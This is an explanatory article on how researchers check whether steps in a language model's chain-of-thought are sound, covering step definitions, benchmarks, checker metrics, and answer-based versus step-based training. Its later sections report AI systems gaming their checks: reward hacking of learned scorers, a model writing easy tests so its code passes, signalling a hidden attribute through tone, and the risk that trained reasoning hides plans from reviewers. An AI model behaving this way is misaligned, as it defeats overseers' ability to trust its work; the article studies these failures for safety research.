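# Checking whether the steps in a language model's reasoning are sound

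## What makes a reasoning step sound

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. When given a problem, it usually writes out intermediate steps before stating an answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought or step-by-step reasoning. This tends to raise the share of right answers, and it produces a text that people and other programs can inspect. Checking the steps is useful because a model can reach a right answer through wrong steps. A student who learns the method from those steps, or a program that acts on one of them, then picks up a mistake that the answer did not reveal.

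### Traces and steps

The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) distinguishes the query (the question and any accompanying documents), the reasoning trace and the answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) counts the answer as the last step of the trace. Here, "trace" also includes the answer and means the full written reasoning for one problem. A step is a segment of a trace that makes a claim or carries out an operation and that a checker can judge separately.

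*TRACES* (2026) reviewed the main methods and found no consensus on what a step is. Uesato and colleagues treated each line as a step. Most later work starts a new step at every blank line, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), which has several models judge a trace together. But models use blank lines differently. In *PROCESSBENCH*, a collection of maths solutions in which experts marked the errors, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that some solutions were split into many short, incomplete fragments while others had several operations in one long paragraph. They removed all the line breaks and had a language model insert new ones. The model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and the team dropped those whose final answer had changed. The *Reasoning Jury* team decided against this method because a model may divide the same long trace differently each time and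 may change the text as it does so. Their own rule accepts a blank line as a boundary only after a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, which makes it more robust on code and algebra. *StepWiser* (2025) instead starts a new step when the purpose of the work changes, for example from solving for a variable to verifying the result.

How a trace is split into steps affects every later measurement. If one step contains an error, 20% of the steps are wrong in a five-step split and 10% in a ten-step split. The split also affects scores for whole solutions. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies the probabilities that each step is correct, so if every step scores 0.95, the same solution gets 0.77 in five steps and 0.60 in ten. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) reports that models trained to score steps can penalise sound reasoning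 when a split breaks a thought in half. Splitting can also make models harder to compare. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) applied the same blank-line rule, with a cap of eight steps, to four models, and their exclusion rates ranged from 0.0% to 14.0%.

Dividing a trace into steps differently can change the share of steps that are correct, but it is less likely to change whether the trace contains an error. The two measures can also give very different results for the same model. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts grade solutions to recent olympiad problems step by step. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct at every step.

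### Valid and sound

The terms "valid" and "sound" come from logic. A step is valid if it follows from what came before it, and sound if its premises are also true. When a step is judged by a person's wishes, it must also respect those wishes to be sound.

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an algebra example in which a step is valid but unsound. The problem states that x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. The first error in the trace is copying 2/5 as 3/5. The second is multiplying out to get 5x = 9x − 20, which should end in 21 because 3 × 7 is 21. The last step, from 5x = 9x − 20 to x = 5, is valid because the equation does give 4x = 20 and so x = 5. It is unsound because the equation it starts from is false. The solution to the original problem is x = 14.

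You et al. define soundness precisely by splitting a chain of reasoning into base claims, which they assume are true, and derived claims. A chain is "hard-sound" if the claims before each derived claim entail it with probability 1. Mathematical reasoning can meet this standard, but everyday reasoning mostly can't. In their example, Sarah puts on running shoes and stretches by the sidewalk as the sun sets, and the conclusion that she is going for an evening run might get a probability of 0.85. So outside mathematics, someone has to choose how much support is enough. They also distinguish unsupported claims from false ones. "Sarah lives in Philadelphia" may well be true, but nothing in the story entails it.

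### Four criteria

People want a reasoning step to be more than sound, and the literature uses inconsistent names for the qualities they want. Lee and Hockenmaier grouped these qualities into four criteria.

- **Groundedness**: the step agrees with the facts in the query. A step that has the drummer Buddy Rich born in Chicago fails if the accompanying document has New York.
- **Validity**: the step contains no error of inference or calculation.
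- **Coherence**: earlier steps have already supplied what the step needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" fails if nothing has explained where the 42 came from.
- **Utility**: the step helps to reach the right answer.

A step can meet one of these criteria and fail another. In the Game of 24, for example, the player must make 24 from four numbers, such as 4, 5, 6 and 7. Opening with 5 + 7 = 12 works, because 12 − 6 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. Opening with 4 + 5 = 9 is valid because the arithmetic is correct, but it has no utility because no combination of 9, 6 and 7 makes 24. If a line is deleted from a correct derivation, the next line is still valid because it ultimately follows from the query, but it becomes incoherent. The statement that Einstein died in 1965 is ungrounded if the query gives 1955, and invalid if earlier steps give his birth year as 1879 and his age at death as 76. *VersaPRM* (2025) uses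 the label "OK", rather than "GOOD", for correct steps that only repeat what the trace already contains.

Soundness covers the first two criteria. The other two are harder to define, especially coherence, because writers often leave out obvious steps and there is no agreed limit on how much they may omit. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of "A part of something is present in that something", which one team of annotators marked as a necessary step and another as unnecessary. They also report that evaluators' scores for groundedness and validity correlated only weakly on a benchmark of commonsense questions, so a checker that is good at judging one may be poor at judging the other.

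Papers define these terms differently, so readers need to check the definitions before comparing figures across papers. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls a whole trace valid when its steps are correct by the rules of the domain and consistent with one another and with the conclusion, which is closer to soundness as defined above. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) adopts the four criteria but scores coherence as whether previous steps support each step, which is nearly validity.

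Soundness is separate from faithfulness, which is whether a trace reflects how the model really reached its answer. As Nwadike and colleagues point out, a model may rely on exactly the steps it wrote down and still be wrong. A trace can also be sound but unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, cites evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by a kind of lookup for "something near 36" plus "something near 60". A trace that showed the schoolbook method of carrying the one would be sound but would not reflect that lookup. Both properties can fail together, as when a trace computes a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and a few lines later uses the correct 13 without mentioning the change. Researchers also define "faithful" differently. Barez and colleagues include procedural correctness in their definition, and many others use the word for consistency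 with the query. A checker can judge soundness from the text and an outside standard, but testing faithfulness takes experiments on the model, such as changing a step to see whether the answer changes.

### Two worked examples

The problem in the first example, from ProcessBench, is to find the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote the solution, and Zheng and colleagues number its steps from 0.

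- Step 0: cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3: cos(−θ) = cos θ, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

Steps 0 and 1 are sound. Step 2 is wrong because its identity lacks a minus sign. The correct identity is cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. At θ = 30°, for example, cos θ is about 0.87 and cos(180° − θ) is about −0.87. Another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, found the error by making this substitution when Zheng and colleagues had it review the solution. The error matters here because the trace is heading toward 28, but cos 208° is about −0.88 and cos 28° is about 0.88. The correct method uses cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which gives cos 208° = cos 152°, and 152 is in the permitted range.

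Step 3 is hard to judge because the equation cos(−28°) = cos 28° is true and follows from a true rule, but its only role in the trace is to carry a false result one line further.

The second example, from Uesato and colleagues, is a solution by a model that was rewarded in training only for correct final answers. The problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every 2 days if he changes his mask two times every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The model first correctly calculates that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks every day. It then writes that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplies 6 × 2 to get 12, the correct answer.

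This trace contains a hidden error, which is a wrong step in a trace whose final answer is right. The trace says that a day contains two days. Checking the answer or the arithmetic would not reveal the error, since the answer and both multiplications are right. Only a reader, or a checker that compares each statement with the facts, would catch it. The sentence could be clumsy English for "there are 2 days in the period", and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that they picked a bad example. Still, a pupil who tried to learn from it would learn nonsense.

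### Why annotators stop at the first error

In the cosine solution, the annotators marked only step 2. Zheng and colleagues explain that the steps after an error are hard to judge. If one step computes x = 2 where x should be 3, the later steps may follow every rule of algebra but use the wrong number, and experts can disagree about whether those steps are "correct". They can agree more easily on the earliest error, and marking only that error takes less work. However, a trace with one error then gets the same kind of label as a trace with ten.

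Researchers who do label the steps after a mistake need a rule for judging them. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first "major mistake" and counted everything after it as incorrect. They defined a major mistake as a step that contains wrong information or that must be undone to reach the correct solution. The face-mask sentence meets only the first condition. Pandit and colleagues judged every step under a strict rule that gave no credit to a step derived from an earlier mistake. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, uses a more lenient rule, under which an earlier error does not by itself make later steps wrong. That is reasonable for a protocol, where the instruction to spin a tube for ten minutes may be right even if an earlier line named the wrong buffer. Step 3 of the cosine solution is an error under the strict rule but not under the lenient one. *Step-by-Step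 Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) treats the labelling of such steps as a choice and notes that earlier literature had no formal definition of a correct step.

Standards also differ on which step contains the first error. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. *LeanPRM* (2026) marks the first step that lacks a justification, even if the step is true. On ProcessBench, the number of steps its checker flagged before the benchmark's labeled error rose from 158 to 236 to 379 over three stages of training. *LeanPRM* suggests that the different standards may explain these early flags but does not test this directly.

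A checker that reads from left to right compares each step with the text before it. A faulty step can pass this test, with the problem showing only when the next step builds on it, so the checker flags the wrong place. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that no rule using only this backward-looking test can always find the earliest point at which a trace breaks down. Wang and colleagues therefore test each step both as a conclusion from the earlier text and as a premise for the next step. Where the two tests disagree, they divide the passage more finely, since one block of text often contains several operations.

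### What a step can be checked against

All of this presupposes something to check against. An external standard is whatever a checker holds a step up to, other than the model's own word. The main kinds are these:

- **The facts in the query.** The question has 2/5, and the trace has 3/5.
- **A rule of arithmetic or logic.** Putting θ = 30° into the cosine identity refutes it.
- **The output of a program.** If a trace reports what a search tool returned, replaying the call shows whether it did.
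- **A proof checker.** Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, accepts a line only if it passes the software's rules.
- **A professional document.** *G3PO* (2026) describes Med-PRM, a scorer of medical reasoning that holds steps to clinical guidelines.
- **An expert's judgement.** In one olympiad solution Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general result after proving it for a single input, and Pandit and colleagues' annotators caught it.
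- **A person's stated wishes.** A traveller has ruled out flying. A step that picks the cheapest flight may follow from the prices and is still unsound for that traveller.

Nwadike and colleagues want mechanical checks wherever they are possible, and treat judgement by a list of criteria as a weaker fallback. However, a mechanical check can fail even when the step is sound. One step in *LeanPRM* correctly used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the check failed because the Lean version named the relevant library result in a form that the installed library did not accept.

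People can't always judge a reasoning step as simply sound or unsound. For PRM800K, the set of 800,000 step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), annotators could mark each step positive, negative or neutral. The neutral label let the researchers put off deciding how to treat ambiguous steps.

### Scoring traces and scoring checkers

The trace error rate measures the model that does the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues define it as the share of traces with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. If 200 traces reach the right answer and 30 of them contain a wrong step, the rate is 15%. The rate excludes traces with wrong answers because comparing the answer with the key already catches them. It therefore counts the face-mask trace but not the cosine trace.

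Other measures grade the step checker. Let P be the share of sound items that it passes and C the share of faulty items that it catches. Then:

balanced accuracy = (P + C) / 2

F1 = 2 × P × C / (P + C)

The second formula is the harmonic mean of the two rates, which is low if either rate is low. It differs from the usual F1 score, which combines precision and recall, so Pandit and colleagues call it "Balanced F1". The items can be steps or whole traces. When the task is to find the first error, a checker counts as catching a faulty trace only if it identifies the step where that error occurs.

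Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is misleading when sound items outnumber faulty ones. If 90 of 100 traces are sound, a checker that labels every trace sound is 90% accurate but catches none of the 10 faulty traces.

| Checker | Sound traces passed | Faulty traces caught | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% | 0% |
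| Lenient | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 57.5% | 33% |
| Even-handed | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The checker that does nothing has the highest plain accuracy of the three. Balanced accuracy ranks them sensibly, but 57.5% is still too high a score for a checker that misses four out of five faulty traces. Its F1 of about 33% (2 × 0.95 × 0.20 / 1.15) better reflects this weakness.

Real checkers can be more lopsided than this. On the first-error task in Hard2Verify, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had a balanced accuracy of 49.44% and an F1 of 2.50%. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), which uses the same F1 formula, calls a checker's overall tendency to accept or reject its strictness. This tendency cannot be determined from F1 alone. On the grade-school problems in ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct had an F1 of 14.3% because it passed 100% of the correct solutions but located the error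 in only 7.7% of the faulty ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a similar F1 of 10.9% on the same problems, but it was too strict, locating 44.4% of the errors and passing only 6.2% of the correct solutions.

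## The view that a checked final answer is enough

Grading a step checker requires traces with labelled steps, and step labels are expensive. On one view, many tasks do not need them. If a program can reliably check whether the final answer is right, and the user wants only the answer, then a wrong step matters only if it makes the answer wrong, which the program would detect.

Checking only the final answer takes much less work than checking each step. Uesato and colleagues used problems whose answers are all whole numbers, so a program could check an answer by comparing two strings of digits. They had to recruit people to read solutions line by line to label the steps. They discarded about 20% of the data because some annotators disagreed too often with the others and some problems were ambiguous, which left 9,856 labelled steps from 1,560 solutions. These were grade-school math problems,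 and labelling the steps in Olympiad proofs or medical diagnoses requires experts.

### The first full comparison

In 2022 Uesato and colleagues ran the first full comparison of training on answers with training on steps. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and a language model with 70 billion parameters. To learn from answers, one version was shown five worked examples, wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and then trained on those that ended in the right number, regardless of their steps. It repeated this for up to five rounds. The other version learned to imitate full solutions written by people. In the test, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem and gave the most common answer.

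The two versions did about equally well. The one trained on answers got 23.5% of the test problems wrong, and the one trained on worked solutions got 22.3%. Answer training used 1 to 4 tokens (words or pieces of words) of supervision per question, while the worked solutions used hundreds. Someone who wants only answers would gain about one percentage point in accuracy from the longer supervision.

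The answer-trained version, however, more often had errors in its steps. Raters read 200 right-answer traces from each model, and the trace error rate was 19.8% for the answer-trained version and 11.4% for the other. These rates are rough, since each is the average of a strict count, in which both raters had to find an error, and a loose count, in which one was enough. The strict and loose counts were 7.9% and 31.7% for the answer-trained version, and 4.8% and 18.0% for the other. For each model, the raters disagreed about more traces than they both found an error in, but the answer-trained version did worse on both counts.

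Uesato and colleagues then added a reward model, a second model that scores solutions. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns only from whether solutions ended in the right answer. A process reward model (PRM) learns from people's labels for each step. Either kind can pick the best of the 96 solutions in the test and can also supply the reward during training.

| Training | How the solution was picked | Final-answer error | Trace error (strict to loose count) |
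|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Answers, with ORM as reward | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Worked solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Worked solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |

Using the ORM as the reward cut the answer-trained model's trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%, close to the rates for models trained on worked solutions. This method needed no step labels. The result therefore supports the view that checking final answers is enough, provided that the reward comes from a model trained on those answers rather than from the answers directly.

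Uesato and colleagues think the outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) had in effect learned to judge steps. After every step, it predicts whether the solution will reach the right answer. On steps that people had labelled, its predictions matched the labels 85% of the time but matched the eventual outcomes, which it had been trained on, only 77% of the time. To predict outcomes perfectly, the ORM would have to compute the answer itself. Recognising a faulty step is probably easier, and in arithmetic a faulty step usually leads to a wrong answer. The researchers warn that the effect may not carry over to subjects where faulty steps often still lead to right answers.

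The figures come from testing a 2022 model on sums that current models solve easily, so they are weak evidence of how often right answers come with wrong steps today.

### Why DeepSeek left step scores out

The best-known case for rewarding answers alone came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how it trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward. R1-Zero wrote 16 solutions to each question. A program rewarded each solution for a right answer (or, for code, for passing tests) and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Nothing scored the steps. The training method, called GRPO, then compared each solution with the other 15:

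advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, ignoring the format reward. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely, and every step in a solution gets the same advantage. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

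DeepSeek's main reason for avoiding PRMs was reward hacking, in which a model learns to write whatever the scorer rates highly, even when it is wrong. The company reports seeing this with learned reward models in large-scale training. Retraining the scorer to keep up would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which charts the history of the project, DeepSeek tried PRMs early on and gave up on them, having found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. DeepSeek also suspected that human patterns of reasoning might stop a model from finding better ones.

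The hacking objection also applies to ORMs, so DeepSeek rejected the remedy that had worked for Uesato and colleagues. The two experiences are compatible because Uesato and colleagues trained against their reward models for at most five rounds, whereas R1-Zero went through 10,400 training steps, which gave it far more chances to find a scorer's mistakes. When DeepSeek later trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero, it used a learned model to reward helpfulness only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked hacking. The objection is weaker for step checkers that are programs, such as calculators or proof checkers, because they leave a model fewer mistakes to exploit.

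Leaving the steps unchecked also made R1-Zero's traces hard to read, and they sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language. The reward made the model slightly less accurate, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result.

### Traces as computation

Some researchers go further and regard a trace as text that a model produces on the way to an answer, not as an argument. They say the text may help the model for reasons unrelated to whether it is true.

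A mild form of this view holds that mistakes in the trace are harmless if the model recovers from them. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, had GPT-4o mark failures, such as invalid inferences and skipped steps, in the traces of 15 small open models. On a set of maths problems, the models trained to reason at length still reached the right answer in 40.8% of the traces that contained a failure, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. On a logic test, the rates were 11.1% for the models trained to reason at length and 24.5% for ordinary models. These rates are somewhat inflated because one of the marked failures is the lucky guess, which has a right answer by definition.

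The radical form of this view rests on a maze experiment in *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), by a group at Arizona State University that includes Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati. The group trained small models from scratch to find a route through a 30 by 30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a trace and a correct route. The trace recorded a run of A*, a standard search algorithm that always explores next the square with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. Each entry in the trace reports one operation, so a program can replay the trace and check that it is sound, meaning that it never enters a wall or breaks the algorithm's rules.

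For a second group of models, they shuffled the traces among the examples, so each maze kept its correct route but came with the search from another maze. The table gives the results on 1,000 new mazes of the type used in training.

| Training examples | Correct routes | Share of correct routes with a sound trace |
|---|---|---|
| Route only | 10.0% | – |
| Route and the maze's own trace | 79.9% | 97.7% |
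| Route and another maze's trace | 83.3% | 0% |

On cave-like mazes, the shuffled traces led to correct routes 89.1% of the time, against 56.2% for the true ones. True steps cannot explain these gains, because the shuffled traces were wrong for the maze the model had to solve. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern matters more. When they shuffled only some of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the shuffled share approached 100%. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, uses such evidence to argue against treating these texts as reasoning.

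The experiment shows that a model can become accurate without sound steps. It is weaker evidence about models in everyday use, which learn from large amounts of human writing where the steps mostly bear on the problem. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, which had already been trained on such writing, but they again supplied the irrelevant traces on purpose. A person reading a shuffled trace would also learn nothing about why the route works.

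### Deleting steps

Another way to find out whether steps matter is to remove them. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) had models answer questions step by step, then removed each sentence of the reasoning in turn and asked the question again with the rest. On 486 medical questions, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 93.4% correctly, and only 1.7% of the deletions changed its answer. When given only one sentence of its reasoning, the model gave the same answer 88.9% of the time.

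Other models behaved very differently. On medical questions, deletions changed the answer 24.4% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini, 64.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 73.2% for Nemotron-Ultra. Gemini and Nemotron answered only 41.6% and 26.2% of the questions correctly, so some of their changes may reflect unstable answers more than careful use of the steps. The rate also varied by subject. On grade-school maths, o4-mini's was 87.5%.

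Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning like Claude's "decorative", but their test of deleting a step can't quite establish that, because the model still has the question and can work out the missing step again. The remaining sentences may also include the conclusion. In their example, the deleted sentence reports a raised count of one type of white blood cell, but a later sentence that names the diagnosis remains.

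A trace may also support its answer in more than one way. If it contains two complete lines of reasoning, deleting a step from one leaves the other intact, so the answer never changes. When GPT-5.4 judged whether reviews were positive, its answers changed after only 0.1% of deletions. Basu and Chakraborty mistakenly claim that it would need at least 1,000 independent lines of reasoning for such redundancy to explain this result.

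Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) do support the general finding in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*. They cut short, deleted, altered and reordered steps in the medical traces of 14 models, and the typical change in accuracy was about zero. A whole trace can still affect the answer when single steps do not. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) reports that asking MedGemma, a medical model, to write out its steps changed 1,262 of its 4,183 answers, 750 of them from right to wrong. In one case the model correctly named atropine as the antidote to a pesticide poisoning, kept reasoning, and chose a drug that would have made the patient worse. Difficulty probably matters too. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written steps should be largely superfluous on easy problems and matter more on hard ones, and a test on which Claude scores 93.4% is easy for Claude.

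None of these experiments measures soundness, since a step that the model did not need may be true or false. The results do weaken the case for checking steps to predict whether the answer is right. If the answer barely depends on a step, an error in that step is poor evidence of an error in the answer. For a doctor who reads the steps before choosing a treatment, the same results make checking more important, because a false step can appear alongside a right answer. Xu and colleagues use "decorative" to mean only that the trace does not drive the answer, and they allow that it may still help a reader to review the answer.

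### When the answer check fails or the reader needs the steps

Checking only the final answer requires a good way to check it, which many tasks lack. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes training on checked answers as limited to verifiable tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming. DeepSeek makes a similar point, citing writing as a task for which it is hard to build a dependable reward. Research has the same problem. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions a famous open problem in mathematics, for which no answer key could have existed when an OpenAI model solved it in May 2026.

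Even with an answer key, the check can be faulty. Basu and Chakraborty had models sort news stories by topic, and used a program to extract each model's choice. The program looked for the category "world" first, so it counted passing uses of that word as answers. After they fixed it, Claude Opus's measured accuracy rose from 27% to 86%, and the measured share of deletions that changed its answer fell from 73% to 3.5%. In training, such a fault or a wrong entry in the key does more damage, because it rewards traces that lead to the wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues themselves favour answer feedback only where the check is reliable and complete.

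Checking only the final answer can also fail people who use the steps. Xu and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and it correctly chose acetazolamide. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", the model still wrote about acute mountain sickness and chose the same drug. In tests of 11 open models, they made similar changes to a patient's age, the severity of a condition or the presence of a symptom. In 72.9% of cases, the trace did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and almost always found the original answer still defensible, so an answer check would rarely reveal a problem. But a clinician reading the trace could be reading about a patient whose details differ from those in the question. The models may sometimes have taken the new detail into account without mentioning it, which this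 measure would not detect.

### Does training on answers make the steps sounder?

Defenders of answer checking also reply that, even if readers need sound steps, training on answers might produce them as a by-product. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that it does.

Their argument began as an answer to a puzzle. Researchers often measure a model by Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts at a problem has the right answer. Models trained on checked answers do better than the original model when K is 1, but with many attempts the original often catches up. Some researchers concluded that the training teaches no new reasoning and only makes existing solutions more frequent. Wen and colleagues object that Pass@K gives credit for lucky answers. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K,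 counts an attempt only if its answer and its reasoning are both correct. For G sampled attempts, of which c count as successes, both measures use the same formula:

1 − (G − c choose K) / (G choose K)

Suppose that 5 of 10 attempts have the right answer but only 1 of those has sound reasoning. With K = 2, Pass@K is 78% and CoT-Pass@K is 20%.

They also prove a theorem about GRPO, the method DeepSeek used. Let p be the share of traces that are sound, a the chance that a sound trace ends in the right answer, and b the same chance for an unsound trace. The average reward is pa + (1 − p)b. On average, a sound trace's reward is therefore (1 − p)(a − b) above this, and an unsound trace's is p(a − b) below it. As long as a is greater than b, training favours sound traces on average. With p = 0.4, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the average reward is 0.54, so sound traces are 0.36 above it and unsound traces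 0.24 below.

The theorem assumes that a is greater than b, and Wen and colleagues accept that this can be false when a model has learned an unsound way of reasoning that happens to give right answers. Even when the assumption holds, an unsound trace that reaches the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one. In the example, 54 of 100 traces would reach the right answer, 36 of them sound and 18 unsound, so a third of the rewarded traces would be unsound.

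To test the claim, Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on checked maths answers. On the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, the trained version had the higher CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. The difference was less clear on two easier sets, and there was none on a set with many physics problems. A model with 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning. The researchers had it check each trace several times and verified some of its verdicts by hand, but the result still depends on the model's accuracy as a judge.

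Experiments with firmer checks of the steps show that training on answers can make the steps either more or less sound. When Uesato and colleagues added answer-based training to the model that had studied worked solutions, final-answer error fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while trace error did not change significantly (11.4% to 12.1%). Valmeekam and colleagues applied GRPO to their maze models, whose traces a program can check exactly. In the model trained on cave-like mazes with true traces, correct routes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those routes with a sound trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Multiplying the two figures gives CoT-Pass@1, which fell from about 46% to 39%. In the model trained on the other type of maze, CoT-Pass@1 rose from about 78% to 88%.

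When Wen and colleagues repeated the training themselves, the share of right answers with correct reasoning rose from the start, but slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. The GRPO formula may explain why such flaws can last. Once every answer in a group is right, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the answers provide no further signal for changing the model's steps.

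## The view that every step should be judged as a person would judge it

When checking final answers provides no further signal, a person who reads the solutions can still point to a faulty step, such as the claim that a day contains two days. Supporters of step-by-step judgement see two advantages in using such readers. Readers can locate an error, while a wrong final answer shows only that one exists. Their judgements also reward reasoning that people endorse, rather than any text that ends in the right number, as an answer check does.

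Locating the error matters most on hard problems. If nearly all of a model's attempts fail, labeling one more attempt "wrong" adds little information. A label that marks the first seven steps as right and the eighth as wrong shows which steps to keep and which one to change.

### From Ought's proposal to OpenAI's

The research organisation Ought made the general case in *The spectrum* (April 2022), which contrasts systems trained on results with systems that people trust because they understand each part. Engineers, for example, expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its components and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

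Ought gave two reasons for supervising the process. Some tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, have no results to learn from. Where results exist, it may be easier for a capable system to corrupt the measurement than to do the work. Ought therefore wanted to break long tasks into short ones that people can demonstrate and judge. For example, to find out whether iron supplements help, a system would check whether each study's subjects resemble the user, whether the study was a randomised trial and how high its risk of bias is, and would discard the studies that fail.

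Ought called this "safety by construction" but expected strong pressure against it, because training all the parts together on one overall measure will almost always improve that measure, and the parts then lose their separate meanings. DeepSeek's later success with rewards based on final answers fits that prediction.

Other alignment researchers applied a similar idea to language models in 2022. They proposed that a model should reason in writing, so that people or simpler programs could read the reasoning and block an action if they disapproved. The reasoning must be faithful as well as sound, because reviewers can't catch a plan that it leaves out. The researchers also warned that training a model to write reasoning that reviewers approve of could teach it to hide what they dislike.

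OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (May 2023) presented step labels as a benefit for alignment, since they train a model directly to produce reasoning "endorsed by humans". Safer methods often perform worse, and researchers call this loss an alignment tax. OpenAI reported a negative tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better, but only in mathematics, and said it was unknown how far the result would extend to other subjects.

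### Less reason to tamper with feedback

Judging actions one at a time may also weaken a system's incentive to tamper with its feedback. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant rewarded for its users' total satisfaction, which it could increase by steering them towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action by itself, a later change in their tastes does not raise the rating of the action that caused it.

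Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) turned this argument into an algorithm in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. Suppose a system can either do its task, which a supervisor would rate 1, or press a button, which the supervisor would rate 0 but which adds 10 to any rating. In ordinary training, the supervisor rates the action the system has just taken, so the task gets 1 and the button gets 10. The algorithm instead draws two actions independently, carries out one and has the supervisor rate the other. If the system has pressed the button, the recorded rating is 11 for the task and 10 for the button. If it has not, the ratings are 1 and 0. The task is rated one point higher in both cases, so on average training favours it. The proof assumes that tampering shifts all ratings equally and that the supervisor can accurately judge an action's long-term value.

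*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) showed that rating each step is not enough to get this protection. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with the rewards that follow it, so the model learned to write correct tests that made the coding easy. For example, if every test of a prime-number checker uses a number that is not prime, a program that always answers "no" will pass.

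Farquhar and colleagues kept the same ratings but trained each step only on its own rating. The model then scored lower on the tests it had written and higher on a separate, thorough set. A step's rating can include an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, but the estimate must not depend on what actually happens next. They broke this rule in a task where a model had to summarise loan applications without revealing nationality. When the rating depended on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the summary, the model learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone. The method can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs.

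In 2022, Uesato and colleagues trained a model one step at a time. The model wrote 96 candidates for each step and kept the one that a process reward model (PRM) scored highest before continuing. Its trace error was 3.8%, compared with 3.4% when the same starting model was trained with an outcome reward model (ORM), but the difference is too small to mean much. The experiment could not test the safety argument because it used grade-school math problems, where there is little to tamper with.

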